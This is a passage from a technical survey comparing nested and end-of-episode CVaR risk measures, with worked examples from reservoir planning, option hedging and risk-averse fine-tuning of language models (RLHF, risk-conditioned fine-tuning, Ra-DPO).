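As α approaches 0, the nested value becomes the total loss on the worst possible path. The probabilities then no longer matter, and the algorithm only has to learn which transitions can occur. In a finite problem with known losses, the total regret can in principle stop growing once the algorithm has observed every possible transition. How long this takes depends on the rarest transition. A transition with a probability of 0.001 still has a 5% chance of not having occurred after 3000 visits to its starting state.

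Features can reduce the need for data if they carry information from common states to rare ones. Under the multipattern assumption, for instance, risk patterns learned in ordinary conditions also determine the risk in states the system has never visited. The assumption is least plausible for a failure with a unique cause, because no pattern learned elsewhere will describe it.

Better control of the simulator is a more reliable remedy. If a designer can start episodes in a state that normally follows two rare events, the designer can learn that state's value without waiting for those events. The backward recursion can use this value directly, whereas a whole-episode gradient cannot use such partial runs without further correction.

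### How errors travel backwards

Let $e_t$ be the critic's largest error at time $t$ over all states. CVaR never changes by more than the largest change in the quantity it evaluates, so without discounting

$$e_t\le\delta_t+e_{t+1},$$

where $\delta_t$ is the new fitting error at time $t$. Coache and Jaimungal's proof that a network can approximate the value function relies on this inequality. A late error can reach the start in full, and errors from different steps can add up, but none of them grows on the way.

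The corresponding proof by Coache and colleagues is looser. It bounds the errors of the two networks separately, and the combined bound triples at every step, growing by a factor of 59,049 over ten steps. This growth comes from the method of proof, since applying the first argument to the sum of the two networks removes it. They are still right to advise that, with many periods, the critic may need more training before each policy update.

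Under the mean, the largest error over all states is often a poor guide because most errors occur in states that have little effect on the objective. Some of those states have a large effect under nested CVaR. If a state belongs to the tail and the system reaches it with probability $p$ in one step, an error there changes the preceding value by $\min(1,p/\alpha)$ times its size, compared with $p$ times under the mean. At α = 0.1, an error of 10 in a tail state reached after three events, each with probability 0.1, changes the value at the start by 10, compared with 0.01 under the mean. A batch of 300 ordinary episodes has only a 26% chance of including a visit to that state.

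Random errors in the critic also bias its risk estimates. Suppose all the next states have a true value of 0, but the critic's errors are independent across states and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The tail average is taken over the states whose risk the critic overestimates most, so at α = 0.1 it is about 1.75σ instead of 0. If this happens at each of ten steps, the value at the start is too high by about 17.5σ. Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk biases the estimate downward, because it favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates. The sizes of both biases depend on the critic's accuracy and not on the real danger, so neither is a safety margin.

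### Missing failures and false records

If a severe transition never appears in the data, all these methods treat it as impossible. A worn pump that breaks in 2% of weeks has a 13% chance of running for a hundred weeks without breaking. Storing old transitions does not help if the break never occurred, and a simulator fitted to the same records will also omit it.

Nesting makes the estimate depend heavily on single records. Suppose a loss of 100 requires three successive events, each with probability 0.1, and α = 0.1. The true nested value is then 100. Among 1000 episodes, about ten reach the state after the second event. If exactly ten do, there is a 35% chance that none of them shows the loss, and the estimated nested value is then 0. If at least one does, the loss has an observed frequency of at least 0.1 in that state, and the estimate is 100, assuming the earlier probabilities are known.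 The end-of-episode CVaR is only 1, and one more loss among the 1000 episodes changes its estimate by 1.

A false record of a loss can do as much harm as a missing one. If the loss is impossible in that state, a single sensor fault that records it raises the nested estimate from 0 to 100.

Even without nesting, the sensitivity to false records that Shapiro and Li described has no limit when losses are unbounded. Suppose a fraction ε of the records, smaller than α, wrongly show a loss of $M$, and all the others correctly show 0. The mean is $\varepsilon M$ and the CVaR is $\varepsilon M/\alpha$, so both grow without limit as $M$ increases, however small ε is. For example, one false loss of a million in 10,000 records raises the mean by 100 and the CVaR at α = 0.1 by 1000, but leaves the value-at-risk unchanged.

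Tail measures are meant to be sensitive to extreme losses. A rule that ignores one faulty record in 10,000 will also ignore a real disaster that happens once in 10,000 runs, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell the two apart. Discarding outliers is a routine step in preparing data, but it is a dangerous default here. Severe records are few, so people can usually check each one by hand.

Capping losses at the largest physically possible value limits the damage from impossibly large entries, and the score used by Coache and colleagues already requires such a bound. With a cap of 100, the false record above would raise the CVaR of the 10,000 runs by only 0.1. But a cap does not protect a rarely visited state under a nested objective. The sensor fault among ten visits produced a physically possible loss of 100, which was enough to determine the value at the start.

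## Comparisons in reservoir planning, investment and hedging

A hydropower operator decides every week or month how much water to release. Released water replaces fuel that thermal power stations would otherwise burn. Stored water protects against a drought, when the operator may run short of energy and have to cut customers off. One dry season seldom empties a large reservoir, so a shortage usually takes several in a row. That makes it a multi-step failure, the kind that nested CVaR weighs most heavily.

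### Planning the release of water

The future cost of a release depends on the levels of all the reservoirs, and a table of this cost for a dozen reservoirs would be far too large. Stochastic dual dynamic programming, which Pereira and Pinto published in 1991, avoids the table. It suits problems with linear costs and constraints, in which the expected future cost is a convex function of the stored water. The algorithm approximates this function from below with a set of planes, called cuts. In a forward pass, it simulates inflows and releases water according to the current approximation to find the levels the reservoirs reach. In a backward pass, it returns to those levels, starting from the last period, and solves the one-period problem for every possible inflow. Each solution gives a cost and a slope, which is the change in cost from one more unit of stored water. The averages of these over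 the inflows define a new cut for the previous period. The two passes repeat until the approximation changes little.

Nested CVaR changes only the averaging. Let inflow $i$ have probability $p_i$, and let $v_i$ and $g_i$ be its cost and slope at the level $\hat x$. The new cut is

$$\sum_i q_i\big(v_i+g_i\,(x-\hat x)\big),$$

where $q_i=p_i$ under the mean, while under CVaR the $q_i$ are the adversary's probabilities. With ten equally likely inflows and α = 0.2, the two costliest inflows each get a weight of 0.5 and the others get none. An iteration takes hardly more work than before.

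Dowson, Morton and Pagnoncelli, in *Multistage stochastic programs with the entropic risk measure*, report that most risk-averse work on multistage problems nests the risk measure. They attribute this to tractability, because existing methods could not solve large problems with the usual risk measures applied at the end of the episode. Nested CVaR's popularity in this field is therefore weak evidence that planners prefer what it measures.

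An invented example shows how the choice of objective can affect shortages. Each of two seasons is dry with probability 0.2, and the reservoir can cover one dry season but not two. A shortage costs 100. The operator can prevent it by buying fuel for 25 before the first season, or for 30 after a dry first season.

| Policy | Average loss | Frequency of shortage | End-of-episode CVaR, α = 0.2 | Nested CVaR, α = 0.2 |
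|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 4 | 4% | 20 | 100 |
| Buy after a dry first season | 6 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Buy at the start | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Optimizing end-of-episode CVaR produces a policy that lets the shortages happen. Optimizing nested CVaR produces one that buys at the start, which costs more than four times as much on average as waiting to buy until after a dry season. Waiting prevents just as many shortages. The early purchase is partly due to the choice of α, since nested CVaR produces the waiting policy at any step level between 0.24 and 0.67.

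The waiting policy is not optimal under end-of-episode CVaR at any α. Above 0.16 the optimal policy never buys, and below 0.16 it buys at the start. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of outcomes under the waiting policy are exactly those with a dry first season. The measure averages losses within that fifth, so a 20% chance of losing 100 scores better than a certain loss of 30. An operator who wants to respond to a warning sign can get that behaviour from a moderate nested objective but not from end-of-episode CVaR.

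### Plans that are solved again

Reservoir and investment planners usually revise their decisions as they go. Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli note that most applications use a rolling horizon, as model predictive control does. In the example, an operator who minimises end-of-episode CVaR at α = 0.2 starts by buying nothing. After a dry season, the CVaR of the remaining loss is 100, so the operator buys fuel for 30. The resulting policy has an end-of-episode CVaR of 30, the worst in the table, compared with 25 for the nested plan. Nesting does better here on a criterion it was not designed for, because the operator did not carry out the original end-of-episode plan.

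Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli formalize this concern as the inherited optimality property. The property holds if the decisions that an optimal initial plan prescribes for a later situation are still optimal when the planner solves the remaining problem there. A formulation is consistent if the property holds in every instance of the problem. In a three-stage inventory problem, they find that several natural ways of measuring risk violate the property.

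The expected conditional risk measures they favour pass it, and they applied one to a pension fund whose sponsoring company owes the members fixed benefits. The severe event is that the company has to put extra money into the fund.

The study compared outcomes at later stages by stochastic dominance, rather than comparing only the first investment decision. One policy dominates another in the first-order sense if, for every threshold, it is no more likely to lose more than that threshold. Some solutions had an attractive first allocation but a very high probability of needing an injection later. First decisions are therefore poor evidence of how well an objective prevents severe events, even though a rolling plan carries out only those decisions unchanged.

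### Solving the end-of-episode problem by recursion

Dowson and colleagues looked for a risk measure that the nested algorithm can optimise without changing the planner's objective. Their motivating case is a retirement fund whose owner cares only about its value on the day of retirement. They call a measure conditionally consistent if its nested and end-of-episode forms rank any two prospects in the same order.

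Two cost trees, adapted from Pflug and Pichler, show that CVaR lacks this property. In both trees, the first stage costs 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and the second-stage cost depends on the first:

| Tree | Second cost after a first cost of 2 | Second cost after a first cost of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (0.1), 4 (0.9) | 3 (0.1), 2 (0.9) |
| B | 6 (0.1), 3 (0.9) | 4 (0.1), 1 (0.9) |

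At α = 0.1, the nested CVaR is 7 for A and 8 for B, while the end-of-episode CVaR is 6.1 for A and 5.3 for B. A planner who uses the nested measure for convenience would choose A, even though A's average cost is 2.5 and B's is 1.7.

The entropic measure ranks the trees the same way in both forms. For two successive costs $X$ and $Y$, the exponential of the sum is a product, so the average can be taken in two stages:

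$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\theta(X+Y)}\big]=\mathbb E\big[e^{\theta X}\,\mathbb E[e^{\theta Y}\mid X]\big].$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by θ gives $\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(X+Y)=\mathrm{ERM}_\theta\big(X+\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(Y\mid X)\big)$. The backward recursion therefore solves the end-of-episode problem exactly. ERM is essentially the only family of law-invariant measures for which this is true. At θ = 1, both forms give 4.01 for A and 3.92 for B.

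The adversary's probabilities also have a closed form, $q_i\propto p_i e^{\theta v_i}$, so the measure fits into the cuts almost as easily as CVaR does, with only an added constant for the penalty on distorting the probabilities. Ordinary floating-point numbers overflow beyond about $e^{709}$, and $e^{\theta v_i}$ can easily exceed that when losses are in the millions. Dowson and colleagues therefore use arbitrary-precision arithmetic, which they found orders of magnitude faster than computing the probabilities with a numerical optimiser.

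The two forms agree, but the level of caution still depends on θ. Once θ exceeds about 1.1, both forms rank A above B, because the largest possible cost is 8 in B and 7 in A. In the reservoir example, the policy selected by the entropic measure never buys fuel when θ is below about 0.01 and buys it at the start when θ is above about 0.32. Between those values, the measure selects the policy of waiting for a dry season before buying, which end-of-episode CVaR cannot select.

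Another advantage of the entropic measure, according to Dowson and colleagues, is that an independent background risk does not affect decisions. If fuel prices add a random cost that is independent of the rain and the releases, that cost raises every policy's score by the same amount. Under CVaR, such a cost can change which droughts fall in the tail, and therefore which policy is best. But a planner who adopts the entropic measure gives up CVaR's simple interpretation as an average over the worst years, and has to choose a θ that suits the currency and the size of the system.

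### Ten hedging decisions in thirty days

Hedging methods are easy to compare directly because simulations take little compute and the loss is measured in money. A bank that sells a call option promises to pay the amount by which a share's price on a set date exceeds a fixed level, called the strike. The bank hedges by holding some of the shares. Under the standard rule, the delta hedge, it holds the number of shares that offsets the effect of a small price change on the option's value. This rule ignores trading costs.

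Cherrat and colleagues compared the two forms of CVaR on a thirty-day option with a strike equal to the initial share price. The simulated share has a volatility of 20% a year and no average growth, and the trader can adjust the hedge on ten dates at a cost of 1% of the value traded. The problem is small enough to solve on a grid, so training noise does not affect the comparison. They computed one hedge that minimizes nested CVaR and another that minimizes end-of-episode CVaR, then scored both by end-of-episode CVaR on simulated paths. The table gives losses as a percentage of the initial share price.

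| Hedge | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-episode optimum for that α | 4.20 | 5.11 |
| Nested CVaR at that α | 4.55 | 5.54 |
| Delta hedge | 4.96 | 5.98 |
| No hedge | 4.59 | 10.45 |

The nested hedge's tail loss is 8.4% higher than the optimum at both levels, about halfway between the optimum and the delta hedge. At α = 0.5, it barely improves on not hedging. These losses leave out the price the bank receives for the option, which is about 2.3% of the share price by the Black–Scholes formula. Subtracting that price from both losses raises the gap to about 18% at α = 0.5 and 15% at α = 0.1, although the differences in percentage points, 0.35 and 0.43, are the same either way.

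Cherrat and colleagues do not report average losses or how often losses exceed a fixed amount. Because the share has no average growth, the average losses of two hedges can differ only through their trading costs.

The end-of-episode hedge does better partly because it responds to earlier losses. Halfway through the month at α = 0.1, with the share price above the strike, it may hold 0.9 of a share after one history and almost none after another. It holds almost none when losses have already put the trader deep in the tail, where the objective is a plain average and another trade only adds cost. Across the situations that usually arise, the target holding varies by 0.16 of a share on average. A risk manager might object to a trader who stops hedging after a bad start, even though this lowers the average loss in the worst tenth of months.

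The two hedges in the test are not equally cautious, because they use the same α but the nested measure applies it ten times. If the errors on the ten dates were independent and normally distributed, a nested objective would need a step level of about 0.66 to assign them the same risk as end-of-episode CVaR at 0.1, and about 0.86 to match end-of-episode CVaR at 0.5. Real hedging errors are not normal, but the calculation suggests that the nested hedges were much too cautious for the criterion used to score them.

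In another experiment, a hedge trained for end-of-episode CVaR at α = 0.1 lost 4.57 when scored at α = 0.5, almost the same as the nested hedge trained at 0.5. This too suggests that some or all of the 8.4% could come from the wrong degree of caution rather than from nesting. Too little caution increased losses far more. A hedge trained at α = 0.5 lost 7.46 when scored at 0.1, compared with 5.25 for a hedge trained at that level. That gap is five times the one between the nested hedge and the optimum.

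The entropic risk measure is time-consistent and depends only on the distribution of the final loss, but training on it still gave a hedge about as far from the CVaR optimum as the nested hedge. The better of two entropic hedges had an end-of-episode CVaR at α = 0.1 that was 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points higher than that of the hedge trained on that CVaR, depending on the market model.

Cherrat and colleagues also measured how the nested value depends on the number of trading dates. They kept the delta hedge, removed trading costs and varied the number of dates:

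| Number of dates | End-of-episode CVaR, α = 0.5 | Nested CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.32 |

Trading more often improves this hedge and lowers the end-of-episode measure by about three-quarters, but it raises the nested measure by 42%. A bank that used the nested measure to decide how often to trade would conclude that it should trade less often, even if trading were free.

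### A daily hedge over a year

Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, view nesting more favourably. They hedge a one-year call on a basket of four US bank shares worth about $100, adjusting the hedge on each of 252 days at a cost of 0.1% of the value traded. They fitted the market model to prices from December 2015 to December 2025.

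Nested hedges were trained with the elicitable method, using six versions of its score, and one end-of-episode hedge was trained at each level. The table shows losses in dollars over 10,000 simulated years, net of the option's price of about $12. A negative average loss is a profit. The nested figures are ranges over the six scores.

| α | Hedge | Average loss | Standard deviation | End-of-episode CVaR at that α |
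|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | Nested | 0.96 to 1.19 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 4.31 to 4.58 |
| 0.075 | End-of-episode | −0.29 | 2.6 | 3.76 |
| 0.05 | Nested | 1.09 to 1.13 | 1.7 to 1.9 | 4.84 to 5.37 |
| 0.05 | End-of-episode | −0.22 | 2.6 | 4.16 |
| 0.025 | Nested | 1.26 to 1.33 | 2.0 to 2.4 | 6.30 to 6.90 |
| 0.025 | End-of-episode | −0.14 | 2.7 | 4.81 |
| 0.01 | Nested | 1.39 to 2.42 | 2.7 to 3.2 | 8.77 to 11.05 |
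| 0.01 | End-of-episode | −0.25 | 4.1 | 9.42 |

At the first three levels, the end-of-episode hedge has both smaller tail losses and a better average result. The nested hedges' results vary less, but that is of little use if their worst years are worse. At α = 0.05, even their average loss over the worst 1% of years is higher, at least $6.37 compared with $5.26 for the end-of-episode hedge.

At α = 0.01, four of the six nested hedges beat the end-of-episode hedge on its own criterion. This is a sign of failed training, because the end-of-episode hedge trained at α = 0.05 scores far better on the worst 1% than the one trained at 0.01. Zhang and Godin suggest that scarce tail samples made training unstable at this level. The result shows how hard it is to train on a very small tail, and is not evidence for nesting.

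The end-of-episode hedge also lacked information it needed. Zhang and Godin leave the trader's accumulated cash out of the policy's inputs because CVaR is translation invariant. This justifies the omission under nested CVaR but not under end-of-episode CVaR, whose best policy can depend on past losses. With past losses as an input, the end-of-episode hedge might have widened its lead.

The case for nesting comes from options with a shorter life. Zhang and Godin took the hedges trained for a one-year option and applied them to options that expire sooner. The table shows end-of-episode CVaR at α = 0.05 for hedges trained at that level, with the logarithmic score for the nested one:

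| Life of the option | Nested hedge | End-of-episode hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.89 | 4.16 |
| 10 months | 4.34 | 4.16 |
| 8 months | 3.94 | 4.22 |
| 6 months | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| 4 months | 3.58 | 4.60 |
| 2 months | 3.58 | 4.63 |

They attribute the pattern to time inconsistency and take it as a reason to prefer nested objectives. Robustness to a change of horizon is useful in practice, for example if the bank closes its accounts every quarter or another trader takes over the position. But the test evaluates the end-of-episode hedge on a horizon it was not trained on. A bank that sells two-month options would train on two-month options, and the end-of-episode objective would then directly target the number in the table.

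Much of the difference also has a simpler explanation. Zhang and Godin observe that the end-of-episode hedge generally holds more shares than the nested one, to earn their average return as a buffer against hedging losses. Two months leaves little time to build that buffer, while the extra shares are risky from the first day. The strategy also relies on the simulated market's average growth, which they estimated from a single decade. If future returns are lower, the one-year advantage could shrink. It would not necessarily vanish, since the end-of-episode hedge also did better than the nested one in Cherrat and colleagues' market, which has no average growth.

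The nested and end-of-episode objectives are even less well matched in caution here than in the thirty-day test. By the same calculation for normal errors, a nested objective over 252 days would need a step level of about 0.94 to match end-of-episode CVaR at 0.05, but the largest level Zhang and Godin tried was 0.075. A higher level might do better, because in their results for the best nested hedge at each level, the average loss in the worst 5% of years rises from 4.73 to 4.84, 5.60 and 7.02 as the training level falls from 0.075 to 0.01. More caution at each step therefore increased losses in the worst years, although unstable training probably contributed at the lowest level.

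### Scoring in the other direction

Neither hedging paper reports the nested CVaR of the end-of-episode hedge. In the thirty-day problem, it is almost certainly no lower than that of the hedge found by the grid calculation, which minimizes nested CVaR up to numerical error. In the one-year problem, finding it would take more training, because a critic has to estimate any policy's nested CVaR, and the critics there are not very accurate.

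For the nested hedge trained with the logarithmic score at α = 0.05, the critic's estimate is $137, and that of a separate critic trained by nested simulation is $150. With another of the six scores, the two estimates are $108 and $154. These figures exclude the price received for the option. Also excluding that price, the end-of-episode CVaR of the end-of-episode hedge is about $16. A seller who bought the whole basket at the start and held it could lose at most about $102, plus the cost of selling the shares at the end.

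The nested hedge was difficult to train. Zhang and Godin needed a separate pair of networks for each of the 252 days. They trained these in groups, working back from the last day, and shifted the values in each group into a range where the score responds well to errors. Training tended to diverge when they left out the shifts, trained all the networks at once or used one network for all the days. The end-of-episode hedge needed no critic, because they could differentiate the final loss directly through the simulator.

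Simulation is also a poor check on the nested value, because a value of this size corresponds roughly to a year in which every day is among the worst 5% possible at that point. Such a year has a probability of about $10^{-328}$, so none of the 10,000 test years comes close, and the critics have to extrapolate to market conditions outside their training data.

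## Tail objectives in the fine-tuning of language models

When a language model writes a reply, much of the randomness comes from the model itself, whereas in hedging it comes from the market and the trader only reacts to it. This difference changes what a nested risk measure acts on and weakens some of the reasons for nesting.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and samples each one from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Fine-tuning adjusts a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then raises the average score the reward model gives to the language model's responses. The loss of a response is the negative of its score. A drift penalty keeps the trained model close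 to a reference model, usually the one it started from.

### Where the chance comes from

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) treats text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token fully determines the next state, and the loss comes only when the response is complete. The only randomness is therefore in the choice of prompt and the model's sampling of tokens.

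A one-step risk measure can be applied either before or after the model samples a token. Once the token is known, so is the next state, and the risk of a known value is that value. A recursion that applies CVaR after sampling and then averages over the tokens therefore returns the plain mean at every α. If the measure is applied before sampling, it takes the randomness of the sampling into account. Suppose a response is harmful, with a loss of $L$, only if the model samples a particular token at each of three successive steps, with probability 0.01 each time. At α = 0.01, the nested value is 0.000001 $L$ if the measure is applied after each token is sampled and $L$ if it is applied before. The CVaR of the complete response is 0.0001 $L$.

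The best argument for nesting, that the probabilities might be wrong separately at each step, is weak for language models because the designer can read the token probabilities directly from the network. These probabilities can still change if someone raises the sampling temperature after training, which makes unlikely tokens more likely at every position. If the model always picks the most likely token, its replies to a given prompt don't vary, so every risk measure gives the same value for that prompt.

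Two other arguments for nesting are also weaker for text generation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, prefer nested measures partly because the best policy for an end-of-episode measure may depend on the history. But in text generation the state already contains the full history, and the accumulated loss that such a policy has to track stays at zero until the response ends. Nesting also keeps later decisions consistent with the original objective, but a model with fixed weights does not re-optimize its policy partway through a response, unless a search procedure chooses among continuations.

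Without a drift penalty, giving the lowest-loss response to every prompt is optimal under the mean, CVaR and nested CVaR. The measures lead to different models only when something keeps the responses random or imperfect, such as a drift penalty, a network that is too small or training that stops early.

### The worst responses and the worst prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues brought CVaR into RLHF because limiting average harm lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. Their algorithm begins with a model already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. It first trains on every response in the batch, then on a steadily smaller share containing the worst ones, following Greenberg and colleagues' schedule. The update is the CVaR policy gradient for complete episodes.

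GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J were fine-tuned on three tasks. One was to complete film reviews positively, and the other two were to continue possibly toxic text without toxicity. For GPT-2 on the reviews and one of the toxicity tasks, the prompts were sorted by how negative or toxic they were. The risk-averse model scored better than ordinary RLHF overall, with the largest gains on the worst prompts. For one prompt with a sentiment score of −2.99, the ordinary model's continuation scored −1.50 and the risk-averse model's scored +0.69.

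These results concern difficult prompts more than rare bad replies to ordinary prompts. The algorithm ranks responses across the whole batch, so the tail can fill with responses to a hostile prompt that usually gets a bad reply. Later work restates the objective as a separate CVaR for each prompt, averaged over prompts. The batch-wide and per-prompt objectives can give weight to very different responses.

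Suppose 1% of prompts are hostile and produce a harmful reply half the time, while the other 99% do so once in a thousand. Training then lowers the rate on hostile prompts from 50% to 2%. At α = 0.01, in multiples of the loss from a harmful reply, the objectives change as follows:

| Objective | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0060 | 0.0012 |
| CVaR over all prompts and replies together | 0.599 | 0.119 |
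| CVaR for each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| CVaR for each prompt, then CVaR over prompts | 1 | 1 |

The pooled version puts 83% of its weight on the hostile prompts and reflects the improvement. The averaged version puts only 9% there and does not reflect it, because the worst 1% of replies to a hostile prompt are still all harmful. The true nested measure in the last row, which has two steps, the prompt and then the reply, does not reflect it either. A designer who worries about hostile users should therefore pool the tail. The averaged version suits someone who wants to reduce rare bad replies to ordinary prompts, where a pooled tail leaves little weight.

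### One model for many risk levels

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes α as an input, so that a user can choose the degree of caution afterwards. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the loss of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let κ be the weight on drift. In terms of losses, the objective is

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\alpha}\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)\big],\qquad G=\ell(x,y)+\kappa\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,\alpha)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

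A small threshold network outputs the reserve $w(x,\alpha)$ from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. It learns from individual responses, using the same kind of update that Luo and Delage use for the value-at-risk, and it can generalize across similar prompts. Estimating the reserve by sorting responses would require a large sample for every prompt.

To make the language model depend on the risk level α, Liu and colleagues add five sets of adjustments to some of its attention parameters, and a small network mixes these adjustments according to α. This adds about 1% to the parameters of Pythia-70M and about 8% to the training time. Stating the risk level in the prompt gave less reliable control.

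The table gives the average loss of Pythia-70M in the worst fraction α of outcomes, so lower values are better. The model was trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at levels in between. The fixed-level models use the method of Chaudhary and colleagues.

| Model | Harmfulness, α = 0.2 | Harmfulness, α = 0.8 | Toxicity, α = 0.2 | Toxicity, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.83 | 2.38 | 0.460 | 0.400 |
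| Trained at α = 0.9 | −5.57 | −8.74 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Trained at α = 0.1 | −8.48 | −9.14 | 0.105 | 0.086 |
| Trained at the tested level | −8.58 | −9.21 | 0.104 | 0.079 |
| Risk-conditioned | −8.54 | −9.19 | 0.105 | 0.083 |

The risk-conditioned model nearly matches models trained separately for each risk level. Liu and colleagues report comparable performance for Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct too. The risk-conditioned model's lead over the best of the five fixed-level models is smaller than the variation between training runs. A separate language model judging safety slightly favored the dedicated models, which won 56% of comparisons at α = 0.2 on the harmfulness task.

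The results on the two safety tasks give little reason to want an adjustable level. When tested at α = 0.8, the model trained at 0.1 does almost as well as the dedicated model, which was trained at 0.8, and better than the one trained at 0.9. Caution does lower the score on the film reviews, where at α = 0.8 the model trained at 0.1 reaches an average probability of positive sentiment of 0.79, against 0.91 for the dedicated model. An adjustable level would be more useful if caution made answers less helpful, but the safety scores do not measure helpfulness.

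There is also a difficulty in the objective itself. For a given prompt, the policy that minimises the average of $G$ is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\ell(x,y)/\kappa}}{N(x)},$$

where $N(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this policy into $G$ gives $-\kappa\log N(x)$ for every response. Its regularised loss is therefore constant, and its CVaR equals its mean. No other policy can have a lower CVaR, because CVaR is never below the mean and this policy already has the lowest mean. The same policy is optimal at every α, so with a sufficiently flexible model and complete training, the risk level would have no effect.

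This happens because the drift term gives a response credit for having become rarer than it was in the reference model, and at the optimum that credit exactly offsets its harm. To give α an effect, the designer can apply CVaR to the loss alone and add the average drift afterwards. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response with a loss of 10 in 1% of cases, every other response has a loss of 0, and κ = 5. The optimal probabilities of harm are then:

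| Objective | Probability of the harmful response |
|---|---|
| Mean loss plus average drift | 0.0014 |
| CVaR of loss and drift together, any α | 0.0014 |
| CVaR of loss at α = 0.1, plus average drift | 0.00000000002 |

Since α did change the models in the experiments, its effect must come from limited networks, incomplete training or the way the algorithms select the tail. Such effects can be useful but may not carry over to a larger model or a longer training run.

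The tests also do not target rare failures. The smallest training level α is 0.1, so a failure that occurs once in a thousand responses makes up only a hundredth of the tail. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved how to choose α for a particular use, and warn that a user could make a model less careful by selecting a large α. They recommend restricting users in high-stakes fields to a validated range.

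### A nested measure that turns into a sum

Zhang and colleagues build a nested risk measure into direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the model on pairs of responses, one preferred by people and one not, without a separate reward model. Their method, Ra-DPO, adds a risk term for each token.

Let $s$ be the text so far and $Q(s,z)$ the risk of adding token $z$, measured as a loss. With a drift penalty at each token, the optimal policy has the same exponential form as before:

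$$\pi^*(z\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s)\,e^{-Q(s,z)/\kappa}}{N(s)} .$$

Rearranging gives the risk in terms of the policy:

$$Q(s,z)=\kappa\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s)}{\pi^*(z\mid s)}-\kappa\log N(s).$$

The derivation then compares each token's risk with the risk of the state, which is ρ applied to $Q(s,z)$ over the tokens the reference model might choose. Subtracting one from the other removes $N(s)$, because ρ is translation-invariant. Adding up these differences along a response $y$ leaves its log-probability ratio and a second term,

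$$D(y)=\sum_t \rho_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big(\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(z\mid x,y_{<t})}\Big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. The usual model of human choices makes the probability of preferring one response a logistic function σ of the difference in total scores. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the training loss is therefore

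$$-\log\sigma\Big(u-\kappa\big[D(y_l)-D(y_w)\big]\Big),\qquad u=\kappa\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\kappa\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} .$$

Ordinary DPO keeps only $u$. If ρ is the mean, $D$ becomes the drift penalty of an earlier method, token-level DPO (TDPO). The derivation works only if ρ is applied before the model samples a token. Zhang and colleagues' first recursion applies it afterwards, where it has no effect, but a later step in their proof applies it before sampling.

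The final penalty, $D$, evaluates each position separately in the context of one recorded response and adds the results, so it is no longer a composition. In a nested measure, the risk at one token includes the risks of everything that might follow each alternative. Suppose the trained and reference models both generate A first with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Training has changed nothing after A, but after B it has almost eliminated a token that has probability 0.1 under the reference model, which gives that token a log ratio of 10. At α = 0.1, $D$ is 0 if the recorded response begins with A and 10 if it begins with B. The nested value from the prompt is 10 either way, because it accounts for both branches.

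The penalty also measures the risk of drift rather than of harm. The log ratio is large for tokens that are much less likely under the trained model than under the reference model. At α = 0.01, cutting a harmful token's probability from 0.01 to one in a million adds 9.2 to $D$, compared with 0.08 if ρ is the mean. Raising a new harmful token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.1 adds only about 0.1. On rejected responses, where training lowers $D$, the tail measure can therefore strongly discourage removing a rare harmful behavior while barely discouraging the addition of a common one. The preference term $u$ can outweigh this effect, but only if the data contain the relevant examples.

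The sign is reversed for preferred responses, so increasing drift lowers the loss. A second version of Ra-DPO prevents this by holding $D(y_w)$ fixed during each update. It also weights the difference between the two terms.

Zhang and colleagues tested Ra-DPO with GPT-2 Large on film reviews and with Pythia models on 170,000 dialogues. It generally predicted human preferences at least as well as TDPO, with less drift. They also compared response quality on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions on which a judge compares two models. The win rates below correct for response length.

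| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO | 44.7 |
| TDPO, second version | 52.2 |
| TDPO, first version | 53.0 |
| Ra-DPO, first version | 53.9 |
| Ra-DPO, second version | 55.7 |

The opponent in these comparisons is a GPT-4 model according to the table's caption, but a 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia according to the paper's text. Pythia is a much more plausible opponent for such small models. Either way, the ranking supports Ra-DPO as a preference-training method. None of the measurements counts severe outputs, so the results do not show whether the per-token tail makes such outputs less frequent.

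### Outputs too rare to appear in a batch

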